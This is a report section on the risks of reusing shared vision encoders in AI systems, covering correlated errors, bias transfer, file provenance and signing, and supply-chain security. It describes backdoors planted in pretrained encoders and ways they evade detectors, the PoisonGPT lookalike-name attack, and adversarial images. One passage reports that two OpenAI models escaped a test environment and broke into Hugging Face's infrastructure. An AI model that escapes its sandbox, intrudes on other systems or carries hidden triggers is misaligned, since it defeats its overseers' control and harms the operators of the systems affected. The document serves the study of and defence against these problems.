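The simple rules matter because some tasks are hard for every system. If VLMs are generally bad at counting, an auditor can predict that the next one will be too without examining the encoder. The test therefore needs some systems with unrelated encoders. If the forecasts fit those systems just as well, they reflect how hard the questions are rather than anything specific to the encoder. MultiMon's forecasts fit two such systems, DALL-E 3 and DeepFloyd, nearly as well as they fit systems that used the audited encoder.

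The questions should test distinctions that people find about equally easy, whether the auditors expect the encoder to lose them or preserve them. Otherwise, the comparison will measure difficulty. Distinguishing a pair accuracy of 40% from one of 60% requires nearly 100 pairs in each group, given a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The benchmark behind CLIP's nine patterns had 15 pairs per pattern.

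The number of systems tested matters as much as the number of questions. A thousand questions can measure one VLM's weaknesses precisely but still provide little evidence about another's. Ten VLMs that share a language model and training data are not ten independent tests either, because a gap in that data will show up in all of them.

The results should count the two kinds of wrong forecast separately, because they have different explanations under the theory. If the auditors report that a distinction is present and a system fails on it, the audit may still have been accurate, since the cause may be under-use or a gap in the connector's training data. If they report that a distinction is missing and a system reliably gets it right, either the system had another source of information about the picture or the audit was wrong.

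## Why systems that share an encoder fail on the same inputs

Reusing a frozen encoder spreads its defects to more systems and makes those systems fail on the same inputs. Suppose a hospital uses one AI system to read X-rays and buys another, from a different company, to check it. If both companies built on the same encoder, the second system may miss exactly what the first misses. The two systems then agree, so nobody looks at the X-ray again.

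### How often systems fail together

If three systems each fail on 5% of inputs and their failures are independent, all three fail on the same input 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000 inputs. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, all three fail on 5% of inputs, which is 400 times as often. Each system is 95% accurate in both cases, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

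When a shared encoder loses a concept, the systems built on it all fail together more often than if their errors were unrelated, but less often than if their errors were identical. Suppose three systems share an encoder that has lost the distinction between left and right, one question in ten depends on that distinction, and the systems answer everything else correctly. Each system has to guess on those questions and gets half of them wrong, which is 5% of all inputs. If they guess independently, all three are wrong on 10% × 1/8 = 1.25% of inputs. A distorted concept is worse, because every system that relies on it gives the same wrong answer.

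| Cause of the failures | All three fail | Compared with independence | Share of one system's failures that another gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated defects | 0.0125% | 1 | 95% |
| Missing concept, independent guesses | 1.25% | 100 | 50% |
| Distorted concept, same wrong answers | 5% | 400 | 0% |

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenization for cases in which the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They measure it as the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected under independence:

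$$H=\frac{\Pr(\text{all }k\text{ systems fail})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{system }i\text{ fails})}$$

The third column of the table gives H. It can be misleading without the failure rates, because its maximum rises as those rates fall. Three identical systems that each fail on 1% of inputs have an H of 10,000, although they fail together less often than three identical systems that fail on 5%. A high H also doesn't prove that the systems share a component, since some inputs, such as badly blurred photographs, are hard for any system.

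For two systems with failure rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of joint failure in terms of ρ, the correlation between their errors:

$$\Pr(\text{both fail})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two systems each fail on 5% of inputs and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 2.6% of inputs, about ten times the 0.25% expected if the failures were independent.

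Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more systems all fail together. If each pair of three systems fails together on 1% of inputs, all three fail together on 1% when those inputs are the same for every pair, and never when they are different for each pair. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 language models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true excess over the prediction could be a good deal smaller or larger.

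### Experiments on sharing data and models

Bommasani and colleagues tested what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often. They first tested shared training data, using US census records to train three models that predicted whether a person was employed, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The three models learned from the same people in one condition and from different samples of the same population in the other.

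Sharing the data usually raised H, both here and on two other datasets, although error rates were nearly identical whether or not the systems shared data. In some cases, separate samples gave an equal or higher H. The effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, for which H stayed close to 1. A fairness test that compares only group averages could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

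The results for shared models fit the hypothesis less well. The researchers built pairs of classifiers for celebrity photographs, one to detect earrings and the other necklaces. They trained some pairs from scratch, fitted others as linear classifiers on frozen CLIP features, and fine-tuned CLIP for the rest. They expected the frozen features to give the highest H and training from scratch the lowest. Instead, training from scratch gave the highest, followed by frozen CLIP and then fine-tuned CLIP.

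Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up oddities of the celebrity photographs, their only training data, while CLIP's much broader training protected the models built on it. If so, the experiment compared two kinds of sharing, because the models trained from scratch shared all their training pictures even though they had no common pretrained encoder.

The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned models came out as predicted for both CLIP and RoBERTa, a text encoder. However, a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged gave about the same H as fine-tuning all of them. The share of weights that systems have in common is evidently a poor guide to how often they fail on the same inputs.

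### Correlated errors in recent models

Systems from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

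In a simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked them independently at random, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the gap is error.

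Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges. A standard formula for correlated votes gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be less than one in the whole test.

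*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 VLMs on a standard set of questions about photographs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. The 17 models were worth about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the best single model was right but a weighted vote of all 17 was wrong. Five of the models belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL, so a mistake they all made was counted five times.

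*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes low correlations between VLMs with different architectures on college-level questions. These questions depend more on specialist knowledge, which varies between models, and this may explain the contrast. In both studies, models from the same family share much more than an encoder, including training data and often a language model, so the correlations can't be attributed to any one shared part.

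Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, compared small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on about 17,000 questions about photographs. For each pair of models, both failed on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. When two models failed on the same question, a GPT-5 model put both errors in the same category, such as counting or spatial relations, 71% to 76% of the time. That agreement is probably inflated, because errors on a question that asks for a count tend to be labelled as counting errors.

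### Tracing shared failures to the encoder

The clearest way to isolate the encoder's effect is to vary the encoder while keeping the language model fixed. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) did this with adversarial images, which are pictures whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to make a model fail. It took images made to attack one version of LLaVA and tested them on versions with other encoders. The images often caused failures in versions with a related encoder, such as another variant of CLIP, but rarely in versions with an unrelated one.

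Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, likewise concluded that attacks cause errors mainly through the encoder. Randomly transforming each picture before encoding it restored much of the accuracy lost to the attacks. This is good evidence that a shared encoder can make systems fail on the same inputs. But adversarial images are made to exploit a particular network, and errors on ordinary photographs may depend less on which encoder is used. The experiments also cover only LLaVA-type models, and robots built on a common encoder might behave differently.

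On ordinary photographs, models sometimes share a weakness that does not come from the encoder. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much the answer probabilities changed in six VLMs. Two were LLaVA models with CLIP, one used SigLIP, and three were Qwen models with their own encoders. Across models, the blur tended to have little effect on answers about the same pictures, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 within families and 0.37 between them.

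Zhang then took 83 pictures on which one Qwen model had not responded to the blur. Blurring changed the other five models' most likely answers on only 6% to 11% of these pictures. Yet linear probes on each model's own encoder distinguished the blurred pictures from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoders' outputs therefore contained information about the blur, but the language models shared a tendency not to use it, and replacing the encoder would not obviously fix this. Not responding to a blur is not always a mistake, though, since a model may be able to answer from the rest of the picture. On MMVP, models made about as many errors on the pictures they were least sensitive to as on those they were most sensitive to.

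### How a distorted concept survives further training

A builder might hope that careful training data will correct whatever is wrong with a pretrained model. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why it may not. The classifier multiplies an input x by weights w, and each training step changes w by some multiple of a training example. After training on new examples x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, the weights are

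$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,x_i$$

for some numbers c<sub>i</sub>. Let v be a feature at right angles to every new example, so that x<sub>i</sub>·v = 0. Then w<sub>new</sub>·v = w<sub>old</sub>·v, and the classifier responds to v exactly as it did before. Training can't correct a response that the new data never trigger.

Freezing the encoder also limits the new layers to recombining the features they receive. If every weighted sum of those features that tracks a person's age also shifts with their sex, a linear classifier can't fully separate the two.

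Salman and colleagues put a yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, pretrained an image classifier on the result, and adapted it to new tasks whose pictures had no squares. Adding a square to a test picture then caused more errors in the adapted networks than in networks pretrained on clean pictures. The effect was strongest with frozen features but also appeared when the researchers retrained every layer. They then added squares at random to the training pictures for the new tasks, so that the squares were unrelated to the correct labels. Retraining every layer on these pictures removed the bias, but training only the last layer on frozen features did not fully remove it.

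A more realistic test used photographs of faces. The pretraining set contained mostly older men and younger women. The researchers froze the resulting features and trained a new age classifier on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age. The classifier still tended to label men as old and women as young.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from short biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they reduced the bias in its word vectors, added random noise to them, or replaced the pretrained weights with random ones. These changes had little effect on the finished classifiers. However much they reduced the bias beforehand, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose original biography used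 "he" as one whose original biography used "she". Bias in the fine-tuning data explained far more of the final bias than bias in the pretrained model did.

The settings differ in several ways that could account for this.

| | Salman and colleagues | Steed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classifying pictures | Classifying text |
| Pretrained weights | Frozen in some tests, retrained in others | Always retrained |
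| New training data | Free of the bias, or balanced | Contained similar biases of their own |
| Change to the pretrained model | Bias added through its training pictures | Word vectors altered, or pretraining skipped |

If the pretraining and fine-tuning data teach the same stereotype, removing it from one makes little difference because the model will still learn it from the other. This fits the results of Steed and colleagues, but they also found evidence that the pretrained model contributed bias. When they removed every mention of terms such as "gay" from the toxicity data used for fine-tuning, the pretrained model still classified a comment consisting only of that word as toxic, while a model without pretraining lost its earlier pattern of bias. Salman and colleagues would predict this, since fine-tuning could not correct the response to a word that never appeared in its data.

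The image experiments match the case of a frozen encoder more closely. They suggest that a distortion can remain even when the data is balanced, and that a builder who can't retrain the encoder has to test the finished system for it.

### The case for a common component

Bommasani and many co-authors wrote in an earlier report on foundation models, quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025), that sharing a model gives "powerful leverage" but that every adapted model inherits the original's defects. The leverage is that the component's maker can repair a fault once for everyone, and many groups can study the same component instead of dividing their attention among ten little-known encoders.

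Systems that use different encoders may still fail on the same inputs. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from web captions, and according to Lo's analysis, such captions give any encoder trained this way almost no reward for learning which colour belongs to which object. DALL-E 3 and DeepFloyd, which don't use CLIP's text encoder, failed on most of the prompts that an audit of CLIP had produced. A company that pays for its own encoder could therefore end up with the same failures and have fewer people looking for them.

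Sharing an encoder can reduce joint failures if the shared encoder is more accurate than the separate encoders would be. Two systems that fail on the same 2% of inputs have a lower joint failure rate than two systems with different, weaker encoders that each fail on 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, because the second pair fails together on 2.6%. Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy mattered in a similar way when two language models judged the same claims. When one type of probe read the models' internal vectors, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

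*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that when competing firms all choose job applicants with the same algorithm, the average quality of their decisions can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each firm would otherwise use.

It is also hard to repair an encoder once for every system that uses it. Tong and colleagues point out that even if CLIP's embeddings were corrected, most systems built on CLIP would need retraining on the new ones. Some repairs avoid this retraining by keeping the encoder's output close to the original, so that existing systems can use the new version directly. Malik and colleagues compared VLMs using encoders repaired this way with VLMs they trained around a different, attack-resistant encoder. Under strong attacks, the VLMs trained around the different encoder answered questions about images 11.7% more accurately on average.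 Their encoders had also received much more training against attacks, so the need for compatibility may explain only part of the gap.

For text, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) gives more support to repairing the shared component. Its method first trains a language model to be less biased on one or more tasks, then fine-tunes it for a new task with no further correction, and the reduction in bias can carry over. To reduce bias, Steed and colleagues changed only the word vectors, which is a shallower repair. Whether a repair lasts probably depends on how much of the model it changes and on whether the model relearns the bias from the new training data.

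A hospital that wants an independent check can measure how often the two systems fail together by running both on the same labelled X-rays. If each fails on 5% of 1,000 X-rays, both should fail on the same two or three if their failures are independent, and on about 26 if their failures have a correlation of 0.5. The hospital can detect a difference that large without knowing which encoder either company used.

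## Checking a component's origin and integrity

An audit applies to one particular file. The fifth premise of the argument for auditing once is that builders use that same file, under the conditions the auditor tested. Builders who retrain an encoder know they have changed it, but a file can also change on its way to them without anyone noticing. Builders therefore need to check the file's provenance (where it came from) and its integrity (whether it has changed since its maker released it).

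### One file on its way to a product

OpenAI released the weights of CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. A copy in the format of a popular software library is on Hugging Face, a public hub for models. A builder's program downloads that copy by name, and the builder's company may then store another copy on its own servers. The table lists what can go wrong along the way.

| Change | Effect on the encoder's output | Does the hash of the weights file change? |
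|---|---|---|
| Someone edits or retrains the weights | Changes, perhaps only for a few pictures | Yes |
| Someone converts the file to another format | None, if the numbers stay the same | Yes |
| Someone rounds the weights to save memory | Usually small | Yes |
| The maker puts a new version under the old name | Unknown | Yes |
| A stranger uploads an altered copy under a similar name | Unknown | Yes |
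| The builder's software prepares pictures differently | Can be large | No |

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the danger of similar names with a model called PoisonGPT. The company altered an open language model from the research group EleutherAI to give a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI".

The last row is the easiest to overlook. CLIP's own software scales a picture's shorter side to 336 pixels and cuts out the central square. For a photograph 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high, this keeps only the middle 56% of the width, so a mug at the left edge never reaches the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 instead pads the photograph to a square, which keeps the mug but shrinks it more. A mug 160 pixels wide becomes about 34 pixels wide, compared with 60 under CLIP's scaling. An audit that used one method is weak evidence about a system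 that uses the other, even though the weights are identical.

CLIP's software also rescales each colour channel by fixed constants, which turn a white pixel's red value into about 1.9. SigLIP's constants turn it into 1.0. A builder who replaces CLIP with SigLIP and forgets to change the constants will get worse vectors without an error message.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common algorithm SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight changes about half of those bits. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If an auditor publishes the encoder's hash and a builder's copy has the same hash, the builder has the file that the auditor examined, regardless of where the copy came from.

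The builder has to get the hash from somewhere safe, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably also replace a hash posted on the same web page. Such intrusions are a realistic worry. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). OpenAI said that no customer data was compromised.

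A digital signature addresses this problem. The maker signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can replace the file but can't sign the replacement in the maker's name.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a project for signing AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced a tool that can sign models of any size and format. According to the project's own description, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool first checks that the signature is valid, then recomputes the hashes of the model's files and compares them with the signed ones. Because a signature covers a whole collection of files, it can protect the image settings file as well as the weights, but the builder's own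 code can still override those settings.

Signers can use an ordinary key pair or Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an online identity, such as an email account. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit, so a maker can notice if someone else signs in its name. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* have the user state whose signature to expect. This matters because anyone can sign a model, including whoever controls the "EleuterAI" account. Google (2023) argued that a tampered model like PoisonGPT would either fail the check or be traceable to the person responsible. But tracing it to a throwaway account would not help much, and a user who copied the expected identity from the fake page would see the check succeed.

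A faulty encoder's signature also stays valid after its maker releases a corrected version, so a builder has to check the version separately.

Model signing is spreading, and HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project, names NVIDIA's model catalogue as an early adopter. But a valid signature shows only that the file came from its maker, not that the model represents the information the user needs. An image search engine built on a signed copy of CLIP would still confuse left and right. Google wrote that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model and proposed adding SLSA, a specification for recording how software was produced.

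### Files that can run code

Some model files are dangerous to open. Older files for PyTorch, the most widely used AI library, are in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Loading a pickle file runs those instructions, which can include commands unrelated to the model. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch has by default loaded only plain data such as weights.

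Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, contains no executable instructions, so a program can read a file without running any of it. The file starts with a list of the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights, and the rest is the numbers themselves. However, some models also come with their own Python code, which a loading library will run if the builder allows it. The format also doesn't check the values of the weights, so a safetensors file can contain a badly damaged encoder.

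Converting a pickle file to safetensors changes its hash even if every weight stays the same. The person converting it can compare the two files array by array to show that the weights are unchanged, then record both hashes. Rounding the weights is different because it changes their values.

A builder can also run a few dozen fixed pictures through the auditor's set-up and through the finished product, then compare the vectors. This would reveal incorrect cropping or colour constants, which a hash of the weights would not. It would probably miss a change to the weights that affects only rare pictures, which the hash would catch, so the two checks work best together.

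### A bill of materials for an encoder

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program and where each came from. When someone discovers a fault in a component, companies can search their SBOMs to see whether they use it. Governments have been extending the idea to AI. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of about 50 elements for an AI SBOM, covering models, datasets, hardware and security. The elements for a model include its name, producer, version, hash, lineage, architecture, training and input preparation.

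These are the entries that would matter most for the encoder in LLaVA-1.5.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Producer and supplier | Made by OpenAI, downloaded from Hugging Face |
| Version | The hub's identifier for the exact revision |
| Hashes | SHA-256 of the weights file and of each settings file |
| Lineage | The 224-pixel CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained further at 336 pixels |
| Architecture | Vision Transformer with 24 layers, 14-pixel patches and 1,024 numbers per token |
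| Input | 336 × 336 pixels, padded to a square, with CLIP's colour constants |
| Output in use | 576 patch tokens from the second-to-last layer |
| Training data | 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, not released |
| Known limitations | Pooled embedding does not separate left from right, with a link to the audit |

The lineage entry lets a builder check whether a fault in one encoder may affect another. The input and output entries describe the conditions of use, which an auditor needs as much as the hash.

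Two open formats can store such a bill of materials so that software can read it. SPDX 3, from the Linux Foundation, can describe AI models and datasets and record which data a model was trained on. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has a component type for machine-learning models, with fields for architecture, datasets, inputs, outputs and technical limitations. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* (2026) explains how to use it. In both formats, a limitation such as "does not separate left from right" is free text, so a program could display it but not easily compare it with what a new system needs.

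The G7's list of "minimum elements" is voluntary, so Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that it can't serve as a minimum. They also consider some elements, such as a model's input and output properties, too open-ended for different companies to complete in the same way. They propose a shorter list, with fields such as name, version, identifiers, hash, licence, supplier, origin and lineage.

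Their list is more realistic, and it would be enough to show that a builder has the audited file. For an encoder, though, the cropping, colour constants and choice of layer belong under input and output properties. A bill that omits those properties can't show that the builder uses the file the way the auditor tested it. Image preparation is also easier to standardise than most of what the G7 put under that heading, because a few numbers and the name of a resizing method describe it almost completely.

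Official guidance for ordinary software won't fill this gap. A group of national cybersecurity agencies updated its minimum elements for all software in July 2026, but one of them, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

### How much of this makers disclose

In practice, many of these fields would be empty. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. They found that makers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out the sections on limitations and evaluation, which are closest to what an audit would report.

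Even a very widely used encoder can have a poor model card. For years, the card for OpenAI's 336-pixel CLIP was automatically generated text that described the model as "trained from scratch on an unknown dataset" and left the intended uses and limitations blank. The CLIP paper has much better information, but a program that compiled a bill of materials from the card would have missed it.

Some gaps are deliberate. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many large AI companies treat training data and model lineage as trade secrets, and recommend recording each gap as a "known unknown" instead of dropping the field. A buyer can then tell whether a supplier doesn't know where a component came from or never looked. Even a signed bill can be wrong, because the signature only proves who wrote the entries. The hash is the only entry in the table that a builder can fully verify from the file alone.

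### When the genuine file contains a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, known to whoever planted it. Backdoors are the hardest case for checks of origin. Someone inside the maker's organisation, or tampered training data, can introduce a backdoor before the maker signs the file, and every hash and signature will then be correct.

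*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed that a backdoor in a pretrained image encoder can survive into classifiers that other people build on it. One altered encoder affected several downstream tasks, and the classifiers kept nearly their usual accuracy on ordinary pictures. The attack worked on OpenAI's CLIP encoder as well as on smaller ones. Existing defences, most of which were designed for complete classifiers, did not reliably stop it.

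A representation audit is poorly suited to finding such a defect because it measures what the encoder distinguishes in the auditor's pictures, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. Further training may not remove the defect either, because the new data are just as unlikely to contain the trigger.

Detectors made for encoders work better than the older defences. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested theirs on more than 400 backdoored encoders and reported consistently high accuracy, even with little or no access to the original training data. But such tests cover only attacks the researchers already know about. The following year, Tao and several of the same colleagues published a new attack that evaded leading detectors.

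*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will find. For some simple types of network, the same holds for tests that also inspect the weights. No general test of a model's answers can therefore certify that it has no backdoor, though the theorem doesn't show that real backdoors are usually this well hidden.

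A detector's results are harder to interpret when backdoors are rare. Suppose one encoder in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored encoders but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 encoders, it will flag about 51, of which about one has a backdoor. A flagged encoder therefore has about a 2% chance of having a backdoor, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody knows how common backdoored encoders are. The 95% detection rate would also apply only to attacks like those used to test the detector.

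Provenance still helps a little by narrowing down who could have tampered with an encoder, though it can't show that the encoder is clean. A user of a signed file from a known maker has to trust that maker and its training data, while a user of an unsigned copy also has to trust the hub and everyone else who handled the file.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Which model suppliers to trust has become a political question in the United States. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models whose weights anyone can download. They compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid to remove. They argue that a model is even harder to trace, because a company can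 download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a report by House committees that uses Cursor, a popular coding tool, as an example. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the report, this became public only after an independent developer identified the original model. The article notes that the committees do not allege that any of the companies broke the law, at least in the first 20 or so of the report's 50 pages.

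Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes a report whose 12 recommendations include a provenance standard, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The main objections came earlier, in response to reports that the government might restrict these models. According to The Next Web, nearly 200 startups asked the Trump administration for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would badly hurt new American companies. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes another letter, which 235 companies eventually signed, arguing that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe" because they can also be breached or misused. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted industry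 experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies.

The committees and the startups disagree more about bans than about provenance. A bill of materials fits the startups' request for targeted safeguards, and it would have disclosed Cursor's base model without forbidding its use. Examining the weights could settle only some of the committees' concerns.

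| Concern | What examining the weights can settle |
|---|---|
| A company renamed a Chinese model | Whether it is an exact copy (by hash), and often whether it is an adapted one (by comparing the numbers), if the examiner has both files |
| The model sends data to China | Very little, since this depends on where the model runs and what it can connect to |
| The model behaves differently on certain topics | Nothing by hash. Testing can find such behaviour but can't rule it out |
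| Developers copied American models | Very little, since training on another model's answers does not copy its weights |
| Anyone can strip out the safeguards | Whether a particular copy differs from the maker's release, but not what other people do with theirs |
| American companies become dependent | Nothing |

Anysphere keeps the weights of Cursor's model private, so an outsider could not have compared them with Moonshot's. Buyers of products like this depend on the company's own disclosure.

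According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees themselves accept that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A file of weights can't open a network connection, but the surrounding software can, particularly if it lets the model browse the web or run commands, so a company checking for data leaks should inspect that software.

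The concern about behaviour is more serious and resembles the problem of backdoors. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This could be an accident of training, and testing the model's code can't show whether it was deliberate. A tester who hadn't thought to mention those topics would have missed the problem. Testers could miss an unexpected weakness in an American model in the same way, so the country of origin is at most a reason to test more, not a substitute for testing.

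The accusation of copying concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. US agencies assessed that six Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026). The industry letter also defended distillation in general as a legitimate research technique (Fortune, 2026). Records of who queried the American models would be much better evidence of whether they were distilled than the Chinese models' weights.

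The report is mostly about language models. For encoders, the national label can be misleading. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is a Chinese model, but its vision encoder started as Google's SigLIP 2 and has many of the same weak spots. A bill of materials that listed only Alibaba as the producer would omit the connection to Google's encoder, and a rule based on the producer's country would treat the two encoders as unrelated.

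## Deciding whether to reuse a component

The fifth premise is that the builder has the audited file and that the audit's conditions match those of the later use. A matching hash proves only the first part. The second can matter a great deal. In 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

### The Ariane 5 failure

The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned the unit with gravity and true north before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would use the same software.

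The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never got that large in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. About 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded the limit, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke apart.

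The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry's report, states that they found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and the inquiry found no sign that anyone had checked the margin against flight path data.

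A full simulation could have exposed the mistake. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulated flights, but in 1992 decided to use a software substitute, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified. Lions accepts the reasons as technically valid, but sees "a definite risk" in assuming that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated critical equipment. When investigators later ran the software with the real flight path, it failed in the same way.

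Lions attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software. Le Lann (1996) disagreed in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* and blamed how the project had captured the requirements of the rocket and its environment. If he is right, examining the software alone could not have shown that it was safe to reuse, because a fact about the new rocket made it unsafe.

An encoder is harder to protect in this way. A specification could have stated Ariane's limit as a single number, but nobody can write down a similar number for the pictures in which an encoder still separates left from right. An encoder given an unsuitable picture also returns vectors of the usual length instead of shutting down, and the builder gets no error message.

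### How safety standards handle reuse

Lions recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the equipment's restrictions on use. The car industry has a formal procedure for this. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", a component not designed for any particular vehicle system. For example, a chip maker doesn't know which car its chip will end up in, so it assumes certain conditions and develops the chip to be safe under them.

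Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what the supplier hands over, including assumptions of use (such as timing limits and the safety mechanisms expected elsewhere in the vehicle), assumptions about the environment, safety analyses, and a manual on how to integrate and test the component. The integrator then has to check that the assumptions are true of the actual vehicle. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, the glossary of a manual from the chip maker Microchip, states that the system integrator must verify and fulfil all of these assumptions.

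For an encoder, an assumption of use might be that objects of interest are at least 16 pixels wide, or that the system reads patch tokens from the second-to-last layer. The audit provides evidence only about systems that meet its assumptions.

Medical software often has no such statement from a supplier. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for existing components without adequate development records, as LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304* explains. An encoder downloaded for a radiology product would usually fit this description, even if it had a valid signature.

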